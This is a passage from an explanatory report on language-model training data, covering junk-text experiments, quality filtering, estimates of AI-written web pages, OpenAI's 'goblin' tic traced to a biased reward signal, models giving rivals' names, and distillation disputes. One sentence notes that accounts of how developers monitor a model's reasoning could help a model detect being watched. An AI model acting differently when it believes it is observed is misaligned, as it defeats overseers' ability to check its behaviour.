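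The first table also suggests that small shares of junk have little effect. At 20% junk, Llama stayed within a point of the control on reasoning, long-context tasks and harm, though the smallest Qwen model lost 5.4 points on long-context tasks at the same share. The researchers calculate that social and other user-generated text made up about 17% of the Pile, an older public training set, and only part of that would count as junk under their definitions. The repair attempts were small. Fifty thousand examples is about 2% of what Olmo 3's reasoning model received in SFT, so the experiment doesn't show whether a developer's full post-training would undo the damage.

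Model size is a weaker reason for reassurance. Llama 3 70B lost 5.0 points on ARC-Challenge after training on popular short posts, but that drop is measured against the original model, so it includes the general effect of retraining.

Xing and colleagues say that they did not try to imitate pretraining from scratch, and that they varied the share of junk to test its effect, not to estimate how much junk the web contains. Their result applies most directly to a developer who updates an existing model with fresh social media posts and little else. It is weak evidence that the tweets in an ordinary crawl damage a model trained on trillions of tokens.

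### Filtering for models trained from scratch

Some experiments test pretraining more directly. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained models of 350 million parameters on subsets of a large web dataset. Each subset contained only the pages that scored highest with a quality classifier like Olmo 3's, which compares web pages with a small trusted collection. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, the simpler companion to ARC-Challenge, generally rose as the filter became stricter. But when the trusted collection consisted of mathematical web pages, accuracy dipped at the strictest setting, probably because the selected text was too specialised.

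The filter did not work in the way developers usually assume. With some trusted collections, the models trained on the most strictly filtered text were worse at predicting the trusted text than a model trained on unfiltered pages. Nait Saada and colleagues explain this from the classifier's score. An ideal classifier gives a page the score

s = p_trusted / (p_trusted + p_web),

where the two terms are the probabilities of finding such a page in the trusted collection and in the web dataset. The score depends on the ratio of the two, so a page can do well by being unlike ordinary web pages, even if it is not especially typical of the trusted ones. Most of the benefit seems to come from keeping bad pages out.

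Larger tests also favour filtering. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), Gemma 3 models of several sizes, trained from scratch on 172 billion tokens, did better on eight tasks with filtered text than with a random sample of the same web datasets. In *FLUX* (2026), unfiltered text made training less efficient regardless of the amount. Rejecting whole documents brought the results level with existing datasets, and removing only the bad lines within documents did better still. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an improved quality classifier made training on English web text 1.35 times as efficient as an established one did, so the same result needed about a quarter less computing.

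These experiments show that filtering helps when there is enough good text to replace what the filter removes. Nait Saada and colleagues, for instance, always kept enough pages to train a model without repeating any. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied the case where good text runs out. They applied five filters of different strictness to 670 million tokens of Common Crawl and trained models of different sizes until the models stopped improving or reached the limit of the computing budget. The strictest filter left 2.1% of the text, about 14 million tokens, which had to be repeated many times during training.

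Unfiltered text gave the worst results when models were trained with little compute, but the best results when they had at least 330 million parameters and enough training. It then outperformed even filters that kept about half of the text. The researchers measured how well each model predicted text from three cleaner datasets, so the improvement was not just in predicting junk.

Mohri and colleagues then added junk of their own, some of it strings of random letters and some of it web pages with the words shuffled. The shuffled pages harmed a model with 15 million parameters, but a model with 330 million eventually did better with them than without them, even when they outnumbered the ordinary pages several times over. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" near "Paris", and the larger model could apparently learn from that.

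On this evidence, developers still need their filters. The researchers estimate that for a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, training without a filter might become the best choice at around 10³⁰ computing operations. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with a trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁶ operations, less than a thousandth of that. The researchers also extrapolated their estimate from pools of at most 10 billion tokens, and the junk in these tests was easy to tell from normal writing. Mohri and colleagues warn that text that looks well written but contains false statements could still do harm, though they did not find large amounts of it in Common Crawl.

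### Toxic text that made a model easier to correct

Developers often filter out insults and hate speech so that a model won't learn to produce them. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues tested the opposite approach. They trained models with a billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of clean text from C4, plus increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the total. The amount of C4 text stayed the same.

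The 4chan text made the untreated models more toxic. On the ToxiGen prompts, an automatic toxicity score rose from 41.4 for models trained on clean data to 49.5 for those trained on data with 10% 4chan text. The researchers then applied "steering", which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. Weak steering lowered the clean model's score to 36.3 and the 4chan model's to 16.3, and the two predicted ordinary text almost equally well. Strong steering lowered the 4chan model's score to 2.6 but clearly reduced its general ability.

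Li and colleagues think that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so a developer can suppress it without disturbing much else. Tests of the models' internal activity support this, though the difference was small. The benefit varied with the method of correction. Preference tuning reduced toxicity to 27.5 in the 4chan model and 38.9 in the clean one, while after supervised fine-tuning the scores were nearly the same, at 37.6 and 39.3. Steering worked best when 4chan text made up 10 per cent of the training data, and larger shares made the steered models worse again. These results come from one small model design and one kind of bad text, so the best share for a commercial model could be quite different, or zero.

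Later work has found limits to the idea. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text related to biological threats from pretraining data left models without the unwanted knowledge, and that the effect was hard to reverse. Filtering did not protect as durably against toxicity or attempts to comply with harmful requests. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) offers an explanation. Once a developer has filtered out a subject such as medicine, a model can learn to refuse questions about it by distinguishing unfamiliar text from familiar. Toxicity is harder to recognise because the words used in toxic text also appear in harmless contexts.

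Adding good examples may also work better than removing bad ones. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems improved a model's behaviour more than filtering out discussions of misbehaving systems. The paper still suggests that some material may be worth removing, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model tell when it is being watched.

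## How much of the crawled web is written by AI?

Few web pages indicate whether a person or a model wrote them, so researchers estimate the AI-written share with detectors, which are programs that look for statistical patterns typical of AI-written text. Four studies published in 2026 produced estimates between 10% and 50%. Much of that spread is due to differences in what the studies counted, but one large gap is harder to explain.

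### Four counts

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of extracted main text, or about 80 English words. They estimate that 23.6% of such pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

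A simple random sample would have contained very few pages from the best-known sites, so the team sorted websites into six tiers by PageRank. This score is based on how many other sites link to a site and how important those sites are. The team included every site in the top tier and a sample from each of the others, then reweighted the results so that each kind of page counted in proportion to its share of the crawl.

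For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 English pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. In July 2026, 10% of the pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the figure was 35%.

The other two studies looked only at new pages. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled at most one page per website from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that stores copies of web pages. They ran a detector on each page's longest paragraph and dropped the page if that paragraph had fewer than 100 words. By mid-2025, about 35% of newly archived English pages were AI-generated or AI-assisted. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, published by the marketing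 firm Graphite in May 2026, covers 55,400 dated English articles from Common Crawl. Half of those from early 2026 were mainly AI-written, according to the average of three detectors.

| Study | Pages counted | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, any language | August 2026 | 23.6% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English only | August 2026 | 32.8% |
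| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages, one per site | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles with a date | Early 2026 | 50% |

All four studies used a detector from Pangram, although Graphite averaged it with two others. If Pangram's detectors miss the same kinds of AI text, every row of the table is affected, so the studies support one another less than they would if each had used a separate method.

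### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

A detector misses some AI text and wrongly flags some human text. Its sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human texts that it correctly leaves alone. The pages it flags are therefore a mixture:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives

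true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a detector with 70% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 12% of 1,000 pages, the true share of pages with AI text is (0.12 − 0.02) / (0.70 − 0.02), or 14.7%. The detector correctly flags 103 of the 147 pages that contain AI text and wrongly flags 17 of the 853 human pages, which makes 120 in all.

This is called the Rogan-Gladen correction. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) applied it to scientific preprints. The corrected share depends heavily on the error rates. If the specificity in the example were 95.5%, the same 12% would mean a true share of 11.5%. If the specificity stayed at 98% but the sensitivity were 36%, the true share would be 29%.

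Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram's free detector, Open Pangram, on 30 snapshots from before 2022, when the web held so little AI text that almost every flag had to be a mistake. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The wrong flags clustered on particular sites, so page templates may have triggered them. Pangram's commercial detector flagged two of 20,100 of these pages, which supports treating the free detector's flags as errors. On benchmark texts, Open Pangram caught 72% of AI-written English but only 36% of AI-written text in other languages.

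The team fitted a statistical model that estimates the AI share and the error rates together and lets the error rates vary by kind of page, instead of applying the formula once to the whole web. The resulting 95% interval, from 22.9% to 24.4%, is narrow, but it depends on an assumption about how the detectors' error rates changed. More flags after 2022 could mean more AI text or more mistakes on newer human writing, and it is impossible to tell which from unlabelled pages alone. The reported model lets the error rates shift once, after 2021. Without any shift, the estimate rises to 27.7%, though that version fits the data much worse. In a small pilot that let the specificity keep drifting, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%.

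A second detector, Binoculars, was meant to independently check the results for English pages. It caught 73% of the AI texts in one benchmark, about as many as Open Pangram. But on recent web pages, it flagged only 8–13% of those that Open Pangram had flagged. In the statistical model, the gap arises because Binoculars misses most of the AI text on the web. That may be right, but it means the 23.6% figure depends almost entirely on one detector.

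### Why Pew's figure is so much lower

Pew and Visokay's team ran Open Pangram on the same archive, one month apart. Pew covered only English pages, so its 10% should be compared with the 32.8% that Visokay's team estimated for English-only pages. Limiting the comparison to English widens the gap, because Visokay's team put the share at 17.0% for pages with no English.

Pew did not correct its 10% estimate for detector error, but doing so would add little. Its detector flagged around 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, which implies a specificity of about 99%. With that specificity and a sensitivity of 72%, the corrected estimate would be 12.7%. The sensitivity would have to be only 28% for the corrected estimate to reach 32.8%.

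A bigger difference is which pages each study counted. Visokay's team excluded 42% of captured pages because they had too little usable text. If English pages failed this test at the same rate and none of the excluded pages contained AI text, 32.8% of the eligible pages would be 19% of all English pages. The researchers estimate that their detector would flag 13–19% of all English pages if they skipped the text extraction. They write that this range "brackets" Pew's 10%. The whole range is above 10%, but it does account for most of the gap between the two studies.

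Different thresholds may account for some of the rest. Open Pangram gives each page a score from 0 to 1, and Pew Research Center counted pages that scored at least 0.2, a cutoff it chose to match Pangram's commercial detector. Visokay's team chose a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human-written benchmark texts. This threshold probably flagged pages more readily than Pew's, since it flagged 4.5% of early English pages and Pew's flagged about 1%.

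Pew also appears to have used Common Crawl's own plain-text version of each page, which Penedo and colleagues found keeps a lot of menu text. Detectors can be sensitive to layout. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) reversed 20–27% of one public detector's correct decisions by changing only the line breaks in AI-written abstracts. Nobody has run both thresholds and both kinds of text on the same sample of pages, so the size of each effect is a guess.

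The figure for pages with enough text is more relevant to training data, because developers usually extract the main text and discard short pages too.

### New pages and old ones

Many web pages predate ChatGPT, so AI's share of new pages is bound to be higher than its share of all pages. The share of new pages is also harder to measure, because most pages have no date. Pew Research Center found a publication date in only 10–15% of the pages in each crawl and warns that these are not a random subset. News sites and blogs, for example, date their pages more often than businesses such as plumbers do.

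Graphite's sample is even narrower because it includes only pages with a date and code that marks them as articles for search engines. Sites that compete for search traffic have the most reason to add this code and also have a reason to publish cheap AI articles, so 50% is probably too high for new pages in general. Graphite's definition is stricter, since it counted only articles written mainly by AI, while Dolezal and colleagues also included pages where AI had assisted. The type of page therefore seems to affect the estimate more than the definition does.

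Dolezal's team used the day the Internet Archive first saved a page in place of its publication date, although the page may be older. The team also took one page per site, which gives a dog-walking service the same weight as a national newspaper. This probably raises the figure, because small sites contain more AI text. The close match with Pew's 35% is partly luck, since Pew's figure covers pages published over more than three and a half years and Dolezal's covers pages first archived in mid-2025.

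Many articles now mix human and AI writing, as Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out. In Graphite's sample, however, Pangram labelled only 1.9% of articles as AI-assisted, and GPTZero labelled only 6.4% as mixed. Mixing may be rarer than people think, or detectors may tend to classify mixed texts as entirely human or entirely AI. Graphite found that its detectors missed less than 2% of AI text on average, but no human had edited the test articles.

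The studies also disagree about the trend. According to Graphite, the AI share of new articles reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two, then stayed near 50% from early 2025 onwards. Visokay's team found that the AI share of all pages rose faster from then on. Both could be true, because the AI share of all pages can rise as new pages replace old ones, even when the share of new pages is flat. But that alone would not explain the acceleration. Business pages and other non-articles may also have caught up with articles, or the detector may be making more mistakes. In the pilot with drifting specificity, the AI share declined towards the end, so the acceleration is much less certain than the overall rise.

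A rough check suggests the figures are not fully consistent. If half of new English pages contained AI text, an overall share of 32.8% would require about two-thirds of the crawl's English pages to have been written or revised since ChatGPT appeared. Pew's figures of 10% overall and 35% for new pages would require less than a third. No study has dated enough pages to show which estimate is closer.

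### Where the AI text is

The studies agree more on where AI text is common than on how much there is. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages in the least connected tier, which includes small businesses and personal sites, and on 11.6% of pages in the most central tier, which includes Wikimedia and the European Union's site. The two least connected tiers accounted for about 79% of the growth since December 2021. The share was 29.5% on .com sites, 14.6% on .org and about 6% on .edu and .gov. Bestvater and colleagues found lower shares in nearly the same order for early 2026: 9.4% on .com, 4.6% on .org and around 1% on .edu and .gov.

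AI-written text also appears on trusted sites such as Wikipedia. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) set two detectors to flag 1% of older articles. The same detectors flagged over 5% of new English articles. The flagged articles were often self-promotional and usually of lower quality.

A single website can also vary greatly from one part to another. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, searched 3.8 million answers on 170 question-and-answer sites for 56 words that language models overuse. By 2024 these words were about 14% more common than the earlier trend predicted. Their use rose by 29% relative to comparable ordinary words on the third of sites where people edited answers least, but did not rise on the most heavily edited third. The word counts show a change in style, but they can't be converted into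 a share of AI-written answers. Editing may also remove the telltale words without removing the AI text.

Much of this text may not be junk. Dolezal and colleagues had people check factual claims from their sample and found no significant link between the share of AI text in a month and that month's rate of false claims. However, they found that AI pages were more alike in meaning than human ones, with an average similarity score 33% higher.

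### From pages to training tokens

A model trains on tokens, and developers filter the pages first, so 24% of pages need not mean 24% of the training data. Let p be the share of pages with AI text, and let r be the number of tokens that an average AI page contributes to the final training set, divided by the number that an average human page contributes. Then

AI share of tokens = pr / (pr + 1 − p)

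If 23.6% of pages are AI-written, the AI share of tokens is 13.4% if AI pages are on average half as long as human ones, and 38.2% if they are twice as long. This calculation overstates the share because it counts every token on an AI page as AI-written. In a test on texts co-written by people and a model, Open Pangram flagged at least a quarter of those in which the model had produced less than a quarter of the tokens.

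Page length raises r. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 30.2% of pages with 300 words or more, but on only 15.2% of pages with fewer than 150. This comparison assumes that the detector is equally sensitive at every length. If short, medium and long pages average 100, 220 and 1,000 words (invented but plausible figures), AI pages hold about 28% of the words in the crawl.

Filters could raise or lower r. AI prose is usually tidy, so rules against stray symbols and broken formatting probably remove less of it. Some quality classifiers, possibly including Olmo 3's, may also give it higher scores. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a classifier used for the earlier Olmo 2 whose examples of good text included machine-written instructions. *GneissWeb* (2025), another web dataset, uses the same classifier alongside one trained partly on synthetic text. A classifier that gives educational pages higher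 scores might lower r by selecting more university sites, where AI text is rare. These differences in scoring can matter more when a filter is stricter. FineWeb-Edu kept about 9% of FineWeb's tokens, and a filter that kept 9% of human pages and 18% of AI pages of the same length would give an r of 2.

The age of the crawl matters at least as much. The growth rates Visokay's team reports imply that about 16% of English-only pages contained AI text in January 2025, just after Olmo 3's cutoff. But Common Crawl released only 36 snapshots between ChatGPT's launch and August 2026, so at least 68 of the 104 snapshots used for Olmo 3 are older than ChatGPT. If the snapshots are similar in size, AI pages made up no more than about 6% of Olmo 3's English crawl before deduplication and filtering. A developer who used only crawls from August 2026 would start with about 33% AI pages.

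Direct measurements of open training sets are scarce. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a 2024 blog post about the dataset of the same name, uses the frequency of certain words as a rough sign of AI text in each crawl. The dataset's developers wondered whether such text might help explain why models trained on the latest crawls did so well. They found "a steep increase" in recent crawls but cautioned that the test was too simple to settle the question. Like Liu's word counts, the measure shows a trend but doesn't give the share of text written by AI. FineWeb and Olmo 3's training data are public, so researchers could estimate r by running a detector on random samples from before and after each filter.

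## What happens when model outputs return as training data?

A chatbot's answer can return to training without appearing on a crawled web page. People publish their chat logs and put AI-written code in public repositories, providers store conversations, and developers reuse answers that their own models wrote during RL. Even if the text is correct and well written, it may pass on something from the old model, such as a word it overuses or its name.

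### Five ways back

Posted text is the easiest to trace, because people often mention which model wrote it. Dolma, an open training set from the Allen Institute, contains a document in which someone asks Claude for good reasons to take an interest in Claude, and Claude replies. Olmo 3's pretraining data contains 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT and 65,831 of DeepSeek. Many of these mentions probably come from people writing about chatbots, but pages that quote a chatbot also expose a new model to that chatbot's style.

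Published chat logs contain the chatbot's answers as well as the users' prompts, and some developers train on both. In 2023, university researchers made Vicuna, an early open chatbot, by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. The Olmo 3 team, however, kept only the prompts from the WildChat logs for its fine-tuning.

The case that AI-written code is a source of junk rests more on inference. Pretraining data such as Olmo 3's includes code, and programmers now publish a lot of model-written code. Some coding assistants add their name to the commit message, the note that accompanies a change, but a training set that contains only the files loses this label. Bad code should be easier to catch than bad prose, since programmers usually run code before they publish it and model developers can run it again. But a program can pass its tests and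 still have a security hole, or repeat a clumsy pattern that the next model learns as normal.

Providers also keep conversations on their own servers. Orr reported that OpenAI's public summary of its training data lists "user data", which could mean whole conversations or only what people typed. Anthropic has accused Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, of secretly using Claude to answer its customers and then storing those conversations for training.

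In the fifth route, the data never leaves the developer's own systems. During RL a model writes many rollouts, and the good ones make convenient example answers for a later round of SFT. OpenAI described this kind of reuse in April 2026, when it explained why its models kept mentioning goblins.

### The goblin case

In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen it use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include those words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

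The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, a few months later, and OpenAI found that they clustered in answers to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. For this personality, the model had hidden instructions to be a playful and wildly enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

To see how large that difference is, imagine 10,000 responses with 300 goblins between them. The 250 Nerdy responses would contain 200 goblins, or 0.8 each. The other 9,750 would contain 100, or about 0.01 each. For any total, the ratio is

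(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

so goblins were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as elsewhere. The playful instructions could account for part of this. They could not account for the remaining third of the goblins, which turned up in responses that didn't have those instructions.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare rollouts with and without "goblin" or "gremlin" for the same task. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It tended to score answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, whereas an unbiased signal would do so in about half. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher the scores were, but even a small bias can matter in RL because training applies it repeatedly.

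This reward applied only when the model was training with the Nerdy instructions. But OpenAI found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. For example, if mentions of goblins doubled in Nerdy answers, they also roughly doubled in ordinary ones, from a much lower starting point.

According to OpenAI, reusing rollouts as training data could then strengthen the habit. The reward makes the tic more common in rollouts, some of those rollouts become SFT examples, and the model trained on them produces the tic even more readily. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

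OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and employees who tested it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress them.

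OpenAI measured the clustering, the reward's bias, the parallel rise and the presence of creatures in the SFT data. The claims that the reward caused the habit and that SFT strengthened it are inferences. Training the same model without the Nerdy reward would be the direct test, but OpenAI reports no such run. Some other change in training could have raised mentions both with and without the Nerdy instructions. The fall in March is weak evidence, since removing the playful instructions would have reduced goblin mentions whether or not the reward caused the habit.

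The evidence on SFT is the thinnest. The search found the examples in the SFT data, but OpenAI doesn't say how many began as Nerdy rollouts or how much they added to the problem. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality and still mentioned creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, which fits the idea that the habit spread through the data. But GPT-5.5 may also have trained with the old reward signal for a while.

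Still, the reward explanation is convincing, because the same signal appears where the habit was strongest and favours the words that spread. The habit was also easier to notice because goblins are rare and conspicuous. A model that started hedging slightly more, or overusing one sentence pattern, could pass that habit on in the same way without any employee noticing.

### Models that give another model's name

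Some models give the wrong name when a user asks who they are. *Some models don't identify with their official name* describes a test of 102 models with 56 queries each. More than a third of the models gave another model's name at least once. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so in 77% of its responses, counting its written reasoning, where it called itself ChatGPT. Kimi K2.5 did so in 39% and introduced itself as Claude in reply to "hi".

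In a later sweep, 190 models each answered eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", five times in each of eight languages, for a total of 320 answers per model. The sweep avoided services that add hidden instructions. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers, or three at most. The average over all models was about 8%, so a minority of models must account for most of the wrong names. The 60% is higher than the figure in the earlier test partly because a rare slip has more chances to appear in 320 answers than in 56.

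When Kimi K2, K2-0905 and K2.5 misidentified themselves, they gave the name Claude about 95–100% of the time. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers, but it used more than a dozen different ones. Errors also varied with the language of the question. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese, while the Qwen2.5 models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, did so often in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked in Chinese, called itself ChatGPT in answer to one question and DeepSeek in answer to another.

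A model that gives the wrong name for itself may have learned that name from the web. People often assume instead that its company trained it on another company's model outputs. That would mean Anthropic had trained Claude on DeepSeek's outputs, but only in Chinese, which seems very unlikely. A commenter on the test of 102 models says that some models trained on text from before 2022, with no name in their fine-tuning data, say they are Siri or Alexa. On this view, a model that has learned to act as an assistant, but not which one, gives the name of a famous assistant from its pretraining data.

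### How a thousand answers can change a model's name

A fine-tuning experiment shows how the two explanations can work together. The researchers took 1,000 everyday questions from No Robots, a public dataset with answers written by people, and collected new answers from several chatbots. They left out questions that asked a chatbot to play a role and deleted every example that mentioned a model, an AI company or anything else about AI identity. They then fine-tuned open models on each set of answers and asked the tuned models 22 questions about identity, eight times each.

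The table shows how often the base version of Olmo 3 32B gave the name of its teacher's family.

| Teacher | Name counted | Before tuning | After human answers | After the teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT | 25.6% | 45.5% | 70.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude | 4.0% | 2.8% | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude | 4.0% | 2.8% | 54.0% |

Training on a thousand answers that never mention Claude made the model call itself Claude in over half of its replies. Training on the human answers, which served as the control, raised the GPT figure by about 20 points, even though GPT wrote none of them. After this control training, the model named an AI in 62.5% of replies, up from 50.0%, and GPT made up a larger share of those names. Learning to answer questions was apparently enough to make the model name the most common assistant in its pretraining data more often.

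Style is the likely cause of the Claude answers. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Shuffling the words barely lowered the accuracy, which suggests that a chatbot's style is recognizable largely from the words it uses. Language models could learn to associate that style with the chatbot's name from web pages where the two appear together. Fine-tuning a model on text in Claude's style would then make it more likely to produce Claude's name.

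Other results fit this account. The effect was larger in models with later pretraining cutoffs, and it was absent in Pythia, whose training data predates ChatGPT. The tuned models also tended to name older and more famous versions instead of their actual teacher, as expected if the name came from web pages. Answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 had little effect on Olmo 3, perhaps because its pretraining data contained too little text in their styles.

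The researchers tested the role of style by rewriting the answers from Claude Sonnet 4 in "caveman" English, such as "Brazil have many cities", and removing the formatting. They used three finished chat models that had shown the largest effects. In two, the new style removed nearly all the effect. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, the rise in claims to be Claude shrank from 66 points to 28, so something in the content must have contributed too. Sun and colleagues also found traces in the content, because their classifier still recognised over 90% of texts after another model had rephrased or translated them.

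A model trained on another model's answers can adopt its name without adopting its views. After training on Claude's answers, Qwen3.5-397B called itself Claude in 40.3% of replies, compared with 4.0% after training on human answers. But when asked about Taiwan, it still called the island an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers, while Claude described the island's status as contested. Teacher models can still pass on other hidden traits.

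The experiment was small, and the researchers trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Results also varied among finished chat models, with almost no effect in Nvidia's Nemotron models, which suggests that later training can teach a model its own name firmly enough to prevent the effect. But the jump from 2.8% to over 50% in Olmo 3 appeared with two different Claude teachers and is much too large to be due to chance.

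### The dispute over distillation

Companies have accused one another of distillation on stronger evidence than a model calling itself by a rival model's name. Strictly speaking, answers collected from a rival's model for training are synthetic data rather than reingested output, but both can leave the same traces in the model trained on them.

Distillation is ordinary practice. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it "widely used and legitimate" when a company does it with its own models. Anthropic objects to rivals distilling its models against its terms of service. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

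| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | Link to the company, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers for RL, harmless versions of politically sensitive questions | Request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
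| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Request data, infrastructure and the timing of its product plans |

Anthropic also says that some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which would produce training data for a reasoning model. It says MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. If Moonshot used every exchange as a training example, it would have more examples than the 2.3 million in the SFT data of Olmo 3's reasoning model. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

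In June, Anthropic made a similar charge against Alibaba. The industry researcher Tian Feng replied in China's state-run Global Times that distillation is common throughout the industry and that Anthropic wants to hold back Chinese competitors (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

The US government joined the dispute in July. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot, which had just released Kimi K3, had targeted Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Several AI experts objected that the officials had offered no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that training a frontier model in 15 days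 deserved a world record, pointing out that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July.

Xian's point is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from scratch on Fable's answers. But fine-tuning takes far less time, and the dates don't rebut the earlier charge about older Claude models. China's commerce ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but it also called the practice widespread in both countries, which makes the denial harder to believe. Both statements appear in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, a translation with commentary from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

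In its September *Threat intelligence report* (2026), Anthropic accused Moonshot of forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude and showing the customers Claude's answers. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts during ten days of observation, according to the Taiwanese news article *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). Moonshot allegedly kept at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning for training. Anthropic also accused DeepSeek of forwarding selected users' requests. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside business hours. People familiar with the matter told The Information that China's internet regulator is investigating both companies over the possible leak of user data (*China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*).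 At the end of September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

Anthropic's accusations rest on its own logs, which outsiders can't inspect. It competes with the companies it accuses, and it argues that such cases justify export controls, which it supports. Even complete logs would show only who asked for answers, not which answers a company used or how much its model gained from them. The detail about specific employees makes it fairly credible that the collection happened, and Anthropic says other companies saw the same activity in some cases.

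### What a wrong name proves

If web text alone can lead a model to give the wrong name, the error is useful evidence of distillation only when distillation would make it much more likely. That probably isn't the case for a slip in one answer out of 300. Kimi's consistent claims to be Claude are harder to dismiss. Together with Anthropic's logs, which are the stronger evidence, they make it likely that a large amount of Claude's output reached Kimi's training data.

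Even for Kimi, the evidence is mixed. In one test on 17 July 2026, Kimi K3 called itself Claude in four of ten answers. But the researchers also found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 used phrases about honesty, like "I want to be direct with you", in 88% of its responses, while Kimi K3 did so in 11%. If Moonshot trained K3 heavily on Claude's answers, other training seems to have masked at least that part of the style. The answers may also have come from other Claude models that use such phrases less often.

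Three days later, the same service gave the name Claude in none of 40 answers. Moonshot had apparently fixed the problem, perhaps by changing the service without retraining the model. A model that gives its correct name may therefore still have been trained on Claude's outputs, because its developer can replace "Claude" with the model's own name throughout the training data or fix the problem after release. Deleting the name from the data doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since Olmo 3 picked up the name Claude from data that no longer contained any mention of it.

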